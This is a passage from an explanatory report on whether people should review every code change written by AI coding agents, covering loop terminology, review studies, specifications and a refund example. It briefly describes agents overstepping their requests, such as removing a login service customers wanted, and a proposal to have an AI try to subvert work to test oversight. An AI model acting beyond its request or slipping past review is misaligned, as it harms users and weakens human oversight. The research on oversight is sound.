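# Software production with and without human review of each change

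## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Software teams change their programs in small steps, and in many companies a colleague must read and approve each developer's change before it becomes part of the product. This practice, called per-change review, works as long as people can read code about as fast as others produce it. Morris (2026) observes in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that coding agents now generate code faster than people can inspect it by hand. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs tools such as tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Some teams have stopped requiring a person to read each change, and a few forbid it.

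People describe these arrangements by saying that a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The phrases come from older fields and people use them loosely, so it helps to consider one particular change before distinguishing them.

### One change in a conventional team

Suppose an online shop's software rounds the tax on some invoices wrongly, so the totals are a cent off. A customer complains, and someone adds a task to the team's queue. The task may come with a specification, a written statement of what the software must and must not do. Here it might require the software to round tax once per invoice instead of once per line, and not to change invoices already sent.

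A developer finds the code responsible and rewrites it. She also writes a test, a small program that runs the rounding code on a known invoice and compares the result with the correct total. She runs the tests on her own machine, fixes what fails and runs them again. Thoughtworks, the consultancy where Morris works, calls this stage the inner loop. The outer loop is everything that happens after she submits her work. Her submission is an artifact, a separate product of the work. Test files and design documents are also artifacts, but in discussions of review the word mostly refers to a code change.

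A developer submits a change as a pull request, a proposal that others can check before anyone merges it into the shared code. Servers then build the program with the change and run the full set of tests, usually along with scans for security holes. Each of these checks is a gate if the change must pass it to go further. A test suite can be a gate because it is an oracle, the testers' word for anything that can distinguish correct behaviour from incorrect. An older invoicing system that works can also be an oracle, because testers can run both versions on the same invoices and compare the results. Oracles cover only some cases. If nobody wrote a test for invoices in yen, which has no cents, the suite will pass whatever the new code does with yen.

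After the change passes the automatic gates, a colleague reviews the diff (the removed and added lines). The colleague may ask why the change also touches the refund code, or send it back, before approving it. The developer then merges the change. The team tests the new version in a staging environment, a copy of the live one, before releasing it to customers. After the release, the team monitors the shop through logs, error counts and response times. If totals go wrong again, someone rolls the release back to the earlier version. Anything the team finds through monitoring goes into the queue as a new task.

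### The same change when no person reads it

In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI engineer Lopopolo (2026) describes the corresponding steps for a team that does not require human review. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote all the code for the team's internal product. In the invoice example, an engineer would prompt the agent about the wrong totals. The agent would check the current state of the code, reproduce the fault and record a video of it. It would then write a fix, use the running application to test the fix, and record a second video. After opening a pull request, it would review its own change, ask other agents for further reviews, and revise until those reviewers were satisfied. It would repair the build if it broke, then merge the change.

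Lopopolo reserves one step for people, escalation, in which the agent hands a case that needs judgment to a person for a decision. He warns that the whole sequence depends heavily on how his team built its repository, and that other teams should not expect it to work for them without similar investment.

The change passes through most of the same stations as a conventional one, but no colleague reads the diff. People still act before, around and after the change. Somebody decided that the complaint was worth fixing and that rounding once per invoice is the right rule. Somebody built the harness, the set of instructions, tools, permissions and automatic checks within which the agent works. In some teams, people also write held-out scenarios, which describe expected behaviour and are kept where the agent writing the code cannot see or change them. Somebody handles the escalations. After release,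 a person may carry out an outcome audit, which examines accepted changes or running software to learn how well the whole process works. For the shop, that could mean recomputing the tax on a thousand real invoices without opening the code. The company remains answerable to the tax office.

The software engineer Addy Osmani draws much the same path in *Software Factories, Light and Dark* (2026). Plans and incident reports feed a queue, a harness takes items from it, automatic checks run, a review gate determines whether the work proceeds, and monitoring of the released software feeds the queue again. Nearly every step in his diagram is very easy to scale except the review gate, which explains why teams want to remove it. Osmani writes that the person "never left the factory" but moved within it.

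### Where the terms come from

Automation researchers described partial human control long before anyone applied the idea to code. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and graded the division of decisions between person and computer into ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it over for execution. At the middle levels, which matter most here, the computer selects an action. At level 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at level 6 it informs the person in time to stop it. From level 7 upwards the computer does the job unasked, and the levels differ mainly in when it tells the person what it did. It always does so at level 7, only on request at level 8, and at the top only if it decides to.

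Reviewing each change is level 5. A rule that merges a change after a day unless somebody objects would be level 6. An agent that merges its own work and sends a notice is at level 7, and one that only records the merge in a log that anyone can read is at level 8.

In the upper-middle region, called supervisory control, a machine decides for itself over short periods while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Later researchers wrote of "out-of-the-loop performance problems", the difficulties people have when they must take over a process they have only been watching. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents intermediate levels of automation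 as one proposed remedy, because they keep the operator involved. A related problem in software is comprehension debt, the growing gap between the code that exists and the code that any person understands. Osmani thinks a team in which nobody reads the code accumulates this debt as fast as possible, even while its tests pass.

The three-way division is familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, gives these definitions:

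- In the loop: the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- On the loop: the robot does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- Out of the loop: the robot does so without any human input or interaction.

Officials and campaigners used different terms from the start. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) matched the campaigners' terms to those in a US Defense Department directive, which uses "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for "on the loop". The directive's term "autonomous weapon system" covers weapons with or without a human supervisor.

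*Losing Humanity* also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but the supervision is too limited to matter. It cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but held that oversight by an operator who is "merely a rubber stamp" would not be effective. Similarly, a code reviewer who approves a diff without reading it is only formally in the loop.

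A person in the loop approves each code change. A person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop takes no part in decisions on individual changes. Late intervention is more useful in software than in weaponry because a team can often roll back a bad release within minutes. However, a rollback does not undo everything the release did, such as sending invoices to customers.

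### Out of which loop?

These definitions all apply to a decision, and a software team makes many kinds of decision, so a person can be in the loop for some and out of it for others. Lopopolo writes that "Humans always remain in the loop", and in the same article that people may review pull requests but are not required to. His engineers are in the loop when they set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and validate outcomes, which he calls working at a different layer of abstraction. They are frequently out of the loop on individual changes, since the agents often merge their own pull requests.

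StrongDM, whose AI team built software for managing access permissions, has gone further than OpenAI, where reading the code is optional. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team instead judges the result using scenarios, often stored outside the codebase. The developer Simon Willison visited the team in October 2025, and in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) he saw in its work a possible future where engineers build and then "semi-monitor" the systems that write the code. People at StrongDM are out of the loop for individual changes, but they are still involved in the process as a whole.

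Morris has proposed definitions for software that differ from the military ones. He separates a "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from a "how loop", which produces the code, tests and designs along the way. The how loop contains smaller loops, down to the innermost one that generates and tests code. For Morris, a person in the loop acts as gatekeeper in that innermost loop. A person out of the loop runs only the why loop and leaves the rest to the agents, which is roughly what people mean by "vibe coding". A person on the loop builds and maintains the harness.

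He distinguishes them by what people do with a bad result. Someone in the loop fixes the artifact or tells the agent how to fix it, while someone on the loop changes the harness that produced it. An in-the-loop developer would fix the cent error by correcting the rounding. An on-the-loop developer would add a check that rejects any code doing its own rounding of money, so the same error cannot come back elsewhere.

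This advice is useful, but it stretches the term "on the loop". A weapons operator on the loop sees an engagement and can stop it, whereas Morris's engineer may never see a particular change, which by the older definition would put the engineer out of the loop on that change. A company that says its engineers are "on the loop" could mean either arrangement, and the two offer quite different protection against a single bad change. Morris expects some standard, frequently repeated work to end up looking much like humans out of the loop.

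### Shapiro's levels

A popular scheme by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro puts all of this on a single scale. Willison lists its six steps, numbered zero to five, in *The Five Levels*.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Programs with suggested completions or snippets copied from a chatbot |
| 1 | The coding intern | Hands over unimportant snippets and boilerplate, and reviews all of it |
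| 2 | The junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and still reviews every line |
| 3 | The developer | Reviews code full time, since AI generates most of it |
| 4 | The engineering team | Works on specifications and plans like a manager, while agents do the work |
| 5 | The dark software factory | Designs the system that turns specifications into software, and reads no code |

A software factory is a system of many agents that build and check software from a queue of tasks. It is called "dark" when no person reads the code, a term borrowed from robot plants that run with the lights off, such as those of the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc. Shapiro calls level 5 "a black box that turns specs into software". He knew of only a handful of people working that way, in teams of fewer than five.

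The scheme is based on a practitioner's observations rather than measurements. Shapiro opens *The Five Levels* by saying that he has seen dozens of companies struggle to use AI for coding, each passing through the same tiers, and that this reminded him of the US government's levels of driving automation. In *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, a level 4 car needs no human driver within limited service areas, and only a level 5 car is fully automated under all conditions. Willison's list of Shapiro's levels has no equivalent of a service area, which makes it easy for a team to give itself one number for all its work.

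Osmani advises deciding separately for each kind of task. He would let an agent run unattended every night to fix one type of minor fault and submit a short diff, but he would have a person read changes to login systems, billing and interfaces that outside customers depend on. Under that rule, a person would review the shop's tax fix even though it is small.

### Writing, reading and releasing

Reports about AI and programming often conflate three claims: that nobody writes the code by hand, that nobody reads it, and that nobody approves its release. Each can be true without the others. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in an interview with Michigan Public (2025) that an engineer should review every line, including lines that agents produce. He accepts code that nobody typed, but wants a person to read it. In teams that practise continuous deployment, every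 merged change goes live automatically, though a colleague may have read each one. A team could also leave the code unread but have a product manager try the new version and decide when customers get it.

The best-known figures measure only how much code AI writes. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. In April 2026, the company's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the share at 75% in *Cloud Next ‘26* and said that engineers approve the code. By his account, then, AI writes most of Google's new code and humans still approve all of it, but the percentage doesn't show how closely they read it first.

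Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If colleagues read all of it, each would have about eight times as much to read on average. This suggests pressure on review, but these figures don't measure how much code was merged unread.

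Pichai has since dropped the measure. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports his view that AI now influences nearly every line, so a percentage is no longer informative. He pointed instead to the first four weeks after Google introduced a tool called Argon, when engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back about a third fewer. Those numbers are closer to what a customer would notice, but four weeks is a short period and, as Mint says, they do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI.

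Outside such companies, even the share of AI-written code is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) says the industry-wide figure has not been measured. It cites a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. "Significantly assisted" code can include a lot that a person typed by hand. Like Google's and Anthropic's percentages, the estimate also doesn't show how much of the code a person read.

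## What human review of every change does, and how well it works

A team that stops reviewing its changes loses whatever those reviews achieved. In the invoice example, the colleague who reviews the tax fix might do five jobs in twenty minutes. She might find a defect, such as a refund that still uses the old rounding. She might ask for a clearer function name, so that the next person can change the code safely. She learns how the shop rounds tax. The developer, knowing she would look, probably ran one more test before submitting. Her approval also records that a second person consented to the change.

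### Older evidence on the five jobs

Code review began as a way to find defects. Michael Fagan of IBM described a formal version in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976). A small group with assigned roles met to go through a design or code. Most teams now use a lighter form, in which one or two colleagues comment on a pull request when they have time.

Evidence that the lighter form finds defects is mixed. In a 2013 study of review at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers mainly wanted it to catch defects, but the reviews dealt with defects less than expected. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that reviewers in that study named understanding the change as their main difficulty. It also cites a 2014 study of three open-source projects by McIntosh and colleagues,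 in which participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release. This is a correlation, and careful teams may both review more and write better code. A 2015 paper by another group of researchers is titled *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*.

Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, according to the company's 2018 case study by Sadowski and colleagues. The improvement in maintainability is hard to measure because it appears months later, when somebody has to change the code again.

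Bacchelli and Bird also found that reviews spread knowledge and kept team members aware of each other's work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) adds onboarding and governance to the purposes of review that earlier research identified.

There is less evidence for deterrence. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment, which did not involve code review, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation. A coding agent has no reputation to protect among colleagues, so any deterrent effect would have to work through the developer who gives it the task.

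Consent is the easiest part of review, since approving a change only takes a click. The recorded approval is useful even if the approver learned nothing, because requiring it prevents one person from putting code into the product alone. But since someone can approve a change without reading it, the record is poor evidence that anyone checked the code.

### How people review agent-written changes on GitHub

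Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted the reviews of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in public repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. They found no recorded review for 20,621 of them (61.38%). Of the 12,975 reviewed pull requests, agents alone reviewed 58.77% and people alone reviewed 10.14%. Both took part in reviewing the other 4,034, or 31.1%, although the paper's running text gives this share as 40.34%. A person took part in a recorded review of 15.9% of all the pull requests.

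In these figures, Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read it closely and approved it. The low overall figure is also due more to which projects the agents work in than to maintainers neglecting agents' work in particular. In repositories that had both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of all agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of all human-written ones.

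The kind of participation did differ within those shared repositories. People handled 25.2% of the reviewed human-written changes without any agent, but only 8.1% of the agent-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 1.6% on human-written changes. The rest included not only criticism but also comments like "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which the researchers put in the same category as detailed technical feedback.

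Other studies of public repositories have mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' changes merged faster than human ones, but that changes from four of the five agents also drew more comments on average. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes made by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than even core members did. For changes made without AI, contributors who owned little of the code tended to wait longer.

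The trend over time is equally unsettled. Agarwal and colleagues collected full histories of public repositories and found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written changes, which suggests that developers grew more careful with agents' work. However, in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only reviewer was the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as an author checking her own work. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

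Bodkin and colleagues measured how much reviewers wrote in repositories from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. From early 2024 to June 2026, people consistently reviewed about 80% of changes with no detected AI use. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their 2024 rate on those changes, and to 36% on changes with traces of AI use. Review rates were lowest for 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those accounts' changes, down from about half.

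Fewer comments per line can mean that reviewers paid less attention, or that the code became cleaner or wordier. In the same study, the median regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code at the end of the period as at the start. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, the number of comments per line would have fallen to about 35% of its starting level, which is close to what happened. This suggests that reviewers' effort stayed roughly constant while the code grew.

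### What reviewers say they do

Two papers published in October 2026 report survey results from reviewers. Both describe 239 practitioners from 31 countries, with the same breakdown by nationality and experience, so they appear to use the same survey and are not independent evidence.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked each respondent matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% initially trusted the AI-written ones less. When asked what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough, 41% chose tests of the risky behaviour for a colleague's change, but only 24% did for an AI's. The most common answer for AI-written changes, at 55%, was being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. If they ran out of time with one part still uncertain, 44% would block an AI-written change, compared with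 19% for a human-written one.

The companion paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), covers reviewers' workload and the terms on which they accept work. About 78% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. For a refactoring (reorganising code without changing its behaviour), 52% would probably accept a human-written change without further explanation if it passed the automatic tests, but only 20% would accept an AI-written one. The paper treats such gaps as upper limits, because the question about AI-written changes always came second and asked specifically about human explanation.

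Reviewers also appear to be teaching less through review. Among 195 substantive answers about communication, 28% described a more transactional tone with AI-written changes. One respondent had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. This is reasonable if nobody will learn from the comments, but it also means that a junior developer who submits such a change doesn't get the explanation.

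These findings are self-reported, and people who answer a long survey about review probably care about it more than most. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues that tested behaviour directly. They asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed code revisions, some of them wrong, and varied whether a label credited a person or an AI. The label made no statistically supported difference, but more complex code led developers to accept more of the wrong revisions. General distrust of AI may therefore offer little protection when a change is hard to follow.

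### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of review under pressure. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

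The company roughly met its goal in the tenth month, when the average active developer opened 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that rise reflects the general trend over the period. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, they estimated the gain from AI at about 1.46 times. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because there were also more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

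| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request, in lines | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
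| Pull requests that merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that received comments fell from 39% to 21% as the total volume tripled. The number with comments still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, slightly more than the growth in the company's pool of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. As in the open-source data, each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention to give.

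Quality did not visibly decline. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although their footnote gives the six-point fall shown above. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

These measures are coarse. A revert rate excludes faults that nobody has noticed yet and faults that developers fix with a new change instead of undoing the old one. The researchers had no data on outages or on how hard the code had become to maintain. They estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was also a favourable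 case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new repositories.

### How much one person can read

Whether people could read every change depends partly on how much code there is. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI, which let agents merge their own work, built a product of about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests, or about 667 lines each. The team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, so a colleague reading one engineer's output would have to read about 2,300 lines daily. At 400 lines an hour, this would take nearly six hours and leave little time for anything else.

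This result depends heavily on the reading speed. At 200 lines an hour the reading would take almost twelve hours, and at 800 it would take three. SmartBear, a company that sells review tools, advises reviewers to stay below 500 lines an hour, based on a study at Cisco, so 400 is towards the fast end of its advice. The result also uses the size of the repository to approximate the number of lines changed. That size leaves out code that agents wrote and later replaced, which would add to the reading, and includes documentation and other files that a reviewer might skim.

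The same calculation gives a very different answer for the company that He and colleagues studied. Its developers opened 44.3 pull requests a month over about 15 active days, or roughly three a day. At the median size of 61 lines, that is under 180 lines a day, or less than half an hour of reading. The average is probably higher because a few very large changes would raise it, but even three times as much code would take only about 80 minutes to read.

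Judging by hours alone, this company could probably have kept reading every change, but it still let its rate of human review fall by 21 percentage points. Reading speed explains why a team like Lopopolo's gave up on reviewing everything, but not why review fell at an ordinary company that had doubled its output, so something else must make review burdensome.

### How approval becomes nominal

To find out what that might be, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads about code review. A language model labelled the claims in a random sample of 3,100, and the researchers used the labels to build, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

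In their account, a heavier load first makes reviews shallower. A practitioner they quote says of an engineer with 200 AI-written pull requests per sprint (a work period of a few weeks) that "they're skimming, not reading". The load also makes reviewers less motivated to do the job well. AI-written code makes this worse because it tends to look clean and idiomatic, which a reviewer who is short of time takes as a sign of correctness. It also often arrives without reasons. A reviewer can ask a colleague about a strange line, but if an agent wrote it, she may have to work out its purpose from the code itself. That work could account for much of the review time that a line count leaves out.

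Suppose the reviewer of the shop's tax fix has seven other requests waiting. The tests pass and the description is tidy. Approving takes a second, whereas working out why the change touches the refund code could take half an hour and would hold up a colleague. If she approves without working that out, most likely nothing bad happens, and she is a little quicker to approve the next one. Her approval looks the same in the log as one given after a careful reading.

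Agarwal and colleagues believe that skimming can lead to more skimming. A reviewer who skims gets less practice at finding faults and understands less of the code, so she is less able to review the next change in depth even when she has time. They present this as a theory to test, and they base it on public arguments, which over-represent early adopters and companies with something to sell. Silent approvals doubled in He and colleagues' data, which fits the first step of this cycle, but nobody has yet measured the whole cycle.

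Complaints about checking in general are also common. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study's finding that verification "has not kept pace". Poor tests could cause such a lag as easily as hurried reviewers.

### Whether a weak gate is worth keeping

If many approvals are nominal, a team might conclude, with good reason, that it would lose nothing by dropping the requirement. Someone who approves code without reading it finds no defects and teaches nobody anything. Such approvals can even do harm if the author and reviewer each check less because they rely on the other. They also cause delay. In He and colleagues' data, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. Most importantly, that company cut back human review substantially and its revert rate did not rise.

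The company's revert rate stayed flat, but people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, and AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. The flat rate therefore cannot show how the company would have fared with no human review, or how much the AI reviewers contributed.

Averages also hide the most serious faults. A team might merge 2,000 changes a month and revert 40 of them. If human review had been stopping one serious fault a month, such as one that puts the wrong tax on every invoice, removing review might raise the number of reverts to 41, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation.

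The other difficulty is that required review is weaker for some changes than for others. About a fifth of the pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study still drew a written comment from a person, and some of the silent approvals presumably followed a proper reading that found nothing wrong. A team that drops the requirement loses these reviews along with the empty ones, unless it has some way to keep them. Older research by McIntosh and colleagues linked participation in reviews to fewer defects, which is a reason to expect little from approvals given without reading the change, but also to restore participation where it has lapsed.

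Approving a change without reading it does nothing for maintainability or shared knowledge, so removing that step harms neither. It still deters carelessness as long as authors believe that somebody might read their work. It also provides a second person's consent, which a team may need for legal or security reasons whether or not it improves the code.

The case for dropping a weak review gate therefore depends on how weak it is in a particular team. Most teams don't know, and approval counts don't measure it. Bodkin and colleagues describe two proposals by Chan and colleagues that would give a better indication. The first is to trace serious defects back to see how much human and automated review each had received. The second is to have an AI system try to subvert the work and see whether the usual oversight catches it. A team could adapt the second proposal to its human reviewers by planting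 known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many they find.

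## Writing the specification

The author of a specification has to anticipate problems before any code exists, which is harder than noticing them when reviewing a diff. Teams accept this because settling a page of requirements may take a person an hour, while reading the resulting code could take days.

In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) places much of the human work at the start, when someone decides what the product is for and how an agent will show that it has done the job. His sample instructions for a small task limit the agent to the stated acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work must meet. Under these instructions, the agent must not change login, billing or the assertions in existing tests, and it must stop and explain if it cannot run a required check. A person still decides whether to merge the result.

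Prohibitions matter because an agent can fulfil a request by damaging something the request did not mention. Osmani imagines an agent that adds GitHub login, finds room for only three buttons, and removes another login service that customers wanted. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites a pilot by Qu and colleagues that measured such overreach in 76 paired scenarios. When the prompt ended with a block listing what was authorised and what was out of scope, the agent never acted outside the request. Without the block, it did so in 17.1% of runs.

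### A refund function that meets its specification

Suppose the online shop wants its staff to be able to refund customers who return goods. The specification might contain these points:

- Goal: staff can refund all or part of an order.
- Acceptance criteria: when a member of staff enters an amount, the shop sends it to the customer's card and records the refund. It accepts any amount from one cent up to the order total and refuses anything else.
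- Forbidden behaviour: the shop never refunds a card other than the one the customer used, and never writes card numbers to its logs.
- Limits on speed and cost: staff get an answer within two seconds, and the feature adds no more than €20 a month to the hosting bill.
- What must stay unchanged: the original invoice and the checkout code.

An agent writes a function that compares the requested amount with the order total, sends the money and records the refund. A customer who paid €100 returns a coat worth €60, and a member of staff refunds the €60. The next day a colleague who doesn't know about the first refund enters it again. The function compares €60 with €100 and pays. The customer has now received €120 for a €100 order, although the program has met every written requirement. Tests based on the acceptance criteria would also pass, since the function accepts €100 and refuses zero and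 €100.01.

The missing condition is that all refunds on an order together must not exceed what the customer paid. Requirements engineers call this an invariant, a property that must always hold. The invariant does not prevent every incorrect refund. If the connection drops just after the payment company has sent a €30 refund, the shop's server may receive no confirmation and send the request again. The customer then gets €60, which the invariant allows because it is below the €100 cap. To prevent this, the specification must also require that repeating a request does not issue a second refund.

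A colleague reading the code might have asked about earlier refunds, or she might have found that the code matched the task and approved it. Review gives the team another chance to think of the second refund, but it does not guarantee that anyone will.

### Experiments on writing more down

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) tested how much difference a more explicit specification makes. Its 72 participants each used ChatGPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, to complete one of two small Python tasks. One group started prompting straight away. A second group first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's longer template also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between several valid results. The researchers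 then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

The shorter template reduced test failures by 8.7%, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2% and cut violations of invariants by 66.1%. Participants without explicit obligations overestimated how correct their code was by about 23 percentage points, while those with the longer template judged theirs more cautiously. When the researchers later changed a requirement, more programs in the longer-template group lost some working behaviour, although each affected program lost less of it.

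The first refund specification resembles the shorter template, apart from its line on forbidden behaviour. It looks orderly but omits the invariant. However, the experiment's hidden test categories closely match the longer template's headings, so the result shows that asking people about invariants leads to code that breaks fewer of them. It is weaker evidence about requirements that no heading would prompt people to consider.

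Some conditions apply to so many tasks that a team can write them once. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) gave five models 50 programming tasks, including a partial refund, with and without the same 267-word text at the start. The text sets rules such as exact arithmetic for money and protection against repeated requests. Dhuri registered the hypotheses and the analysis in advance. Automatic checkers found fewer defects with the text for all five models, and where the two versions of a task differed, the one with the text was better 95 times out of 100. The rules came from Dhuri's own book and most of the checkers looked for breaches of them, but an independent security scanner also found fewer serious issues, 11 with the text and 53 without it.

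These general rules would address the shop's repeated €30 payment but would not supply the cap on total refunds, because a fixed text cannot contain the requirements of a particular task, as Dhuri acknowledges.

Writing a condition down does not ensure that an agent follows it. Abdo and Brom cite a benchmark called ANCHOR, on which the best system satisfied 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed on every item. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, under the same specification-driven routine, a setup using GLM broke the specified data types and interfaces more often than one using Opus, and developers had to step in. In *CodeSpec* (2026), an agent built around executable specifications completed 28 of 200 feature-development tasks, compared with 18 to 26 for four other agents on the same underlying model. On a set of 100 tasks, however,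 it completed 17, while one of the other agents completed 24.

Evidence from real projects is less conclusive. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) scored the specifications in 114 public repositories. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits (recorded changes) in the top-scoring third and 20.4% in the bottom third. But the top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, so better staffing may explain the difference. Results for bugs relative to the amount of code were mixed.

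### Farrag's productivity-reliability paradox

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) makes the most ambitious argument for specifications. It reviews 67 sources that appear to contradict one another. In controlled studies, developers using AI finished well-defined tasks 20% to 56% faster. In a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced developers working on mature projects were 19% slower with early-2025 AI tools. Among more than 10,000 developers, teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests, but their review times rose by 91% and their companies delivered software no faster.

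Farrag attributes this pattern to code generators whose output varies from run to run, combined with too little discipline in writing specifications. The remedy is to specify more as the stakes rise. Reviewing the output afterwards is enough for a self-contained cosmetic change. A change that cuts across the system needs an approved specification that a machine can check, and anything that handles payments also needs fixed rules that apply to the whole project. The refund function would belong to this last group.

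Farrag also reports a pilot with 14 engineers in three teams at one company. They worked as usual for two months, then used GitHub's Spec Kit for two months, with which a team turns a statement of intent into a plan and then into small tasks.

| Measure | Before | With Spec Kit |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to deliver a feature | 8–12 working days | 6–9 working days |
| Late urgent fixes per sprint | 3–5 | 1–2 |
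| Rollbacks per month | 2–4 | 0–1 |
| Changed lines reverted within two weeks | 12–18% | 6–10% |
| Time spent writing specifications | none | 45–90 minutes per medium feature |

The figures are encouraging but rough. No team continued without Spec Kit for comparison, and Farrag acknowledges that the AI models may have improved during the study. Farrag also does not report that anyone stopped reviewing code, so the pilot concerns specifications used alongside review.

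This evidence does not fully support Farrag's conclusion that specification discipline, "not model capability", limits reliability. Reviews could take longer because there are nearly twice as many changes to read, and the comparison of GLM with Opus suggests that the choice of model matters even when the specification routine is the same. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) instead attributes the paradox to applying uniform controls to work of very different risk, and criticises Farrag's remedy as equally uniform. That criticism is only partly fair, since Farrag tells teams in the guide to vary the controls from task to task.

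### Abenhaïm's change to 189 files

Abenhaïm (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, used a specification in place of any human review of the code. He is the only developer of an extension that adds an AI coding agent to the editor VS Code. The extension has 717,725 lines of code in 3,648 files. When a user closed the panel showing an AI request, the request ended. He wanted it to keep running, so that a user who reopened the panel would find the text still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the code relied on the panel staying open, and he thought it was practically infeasible to convert it gradually. No existing test covered the new behaviour.

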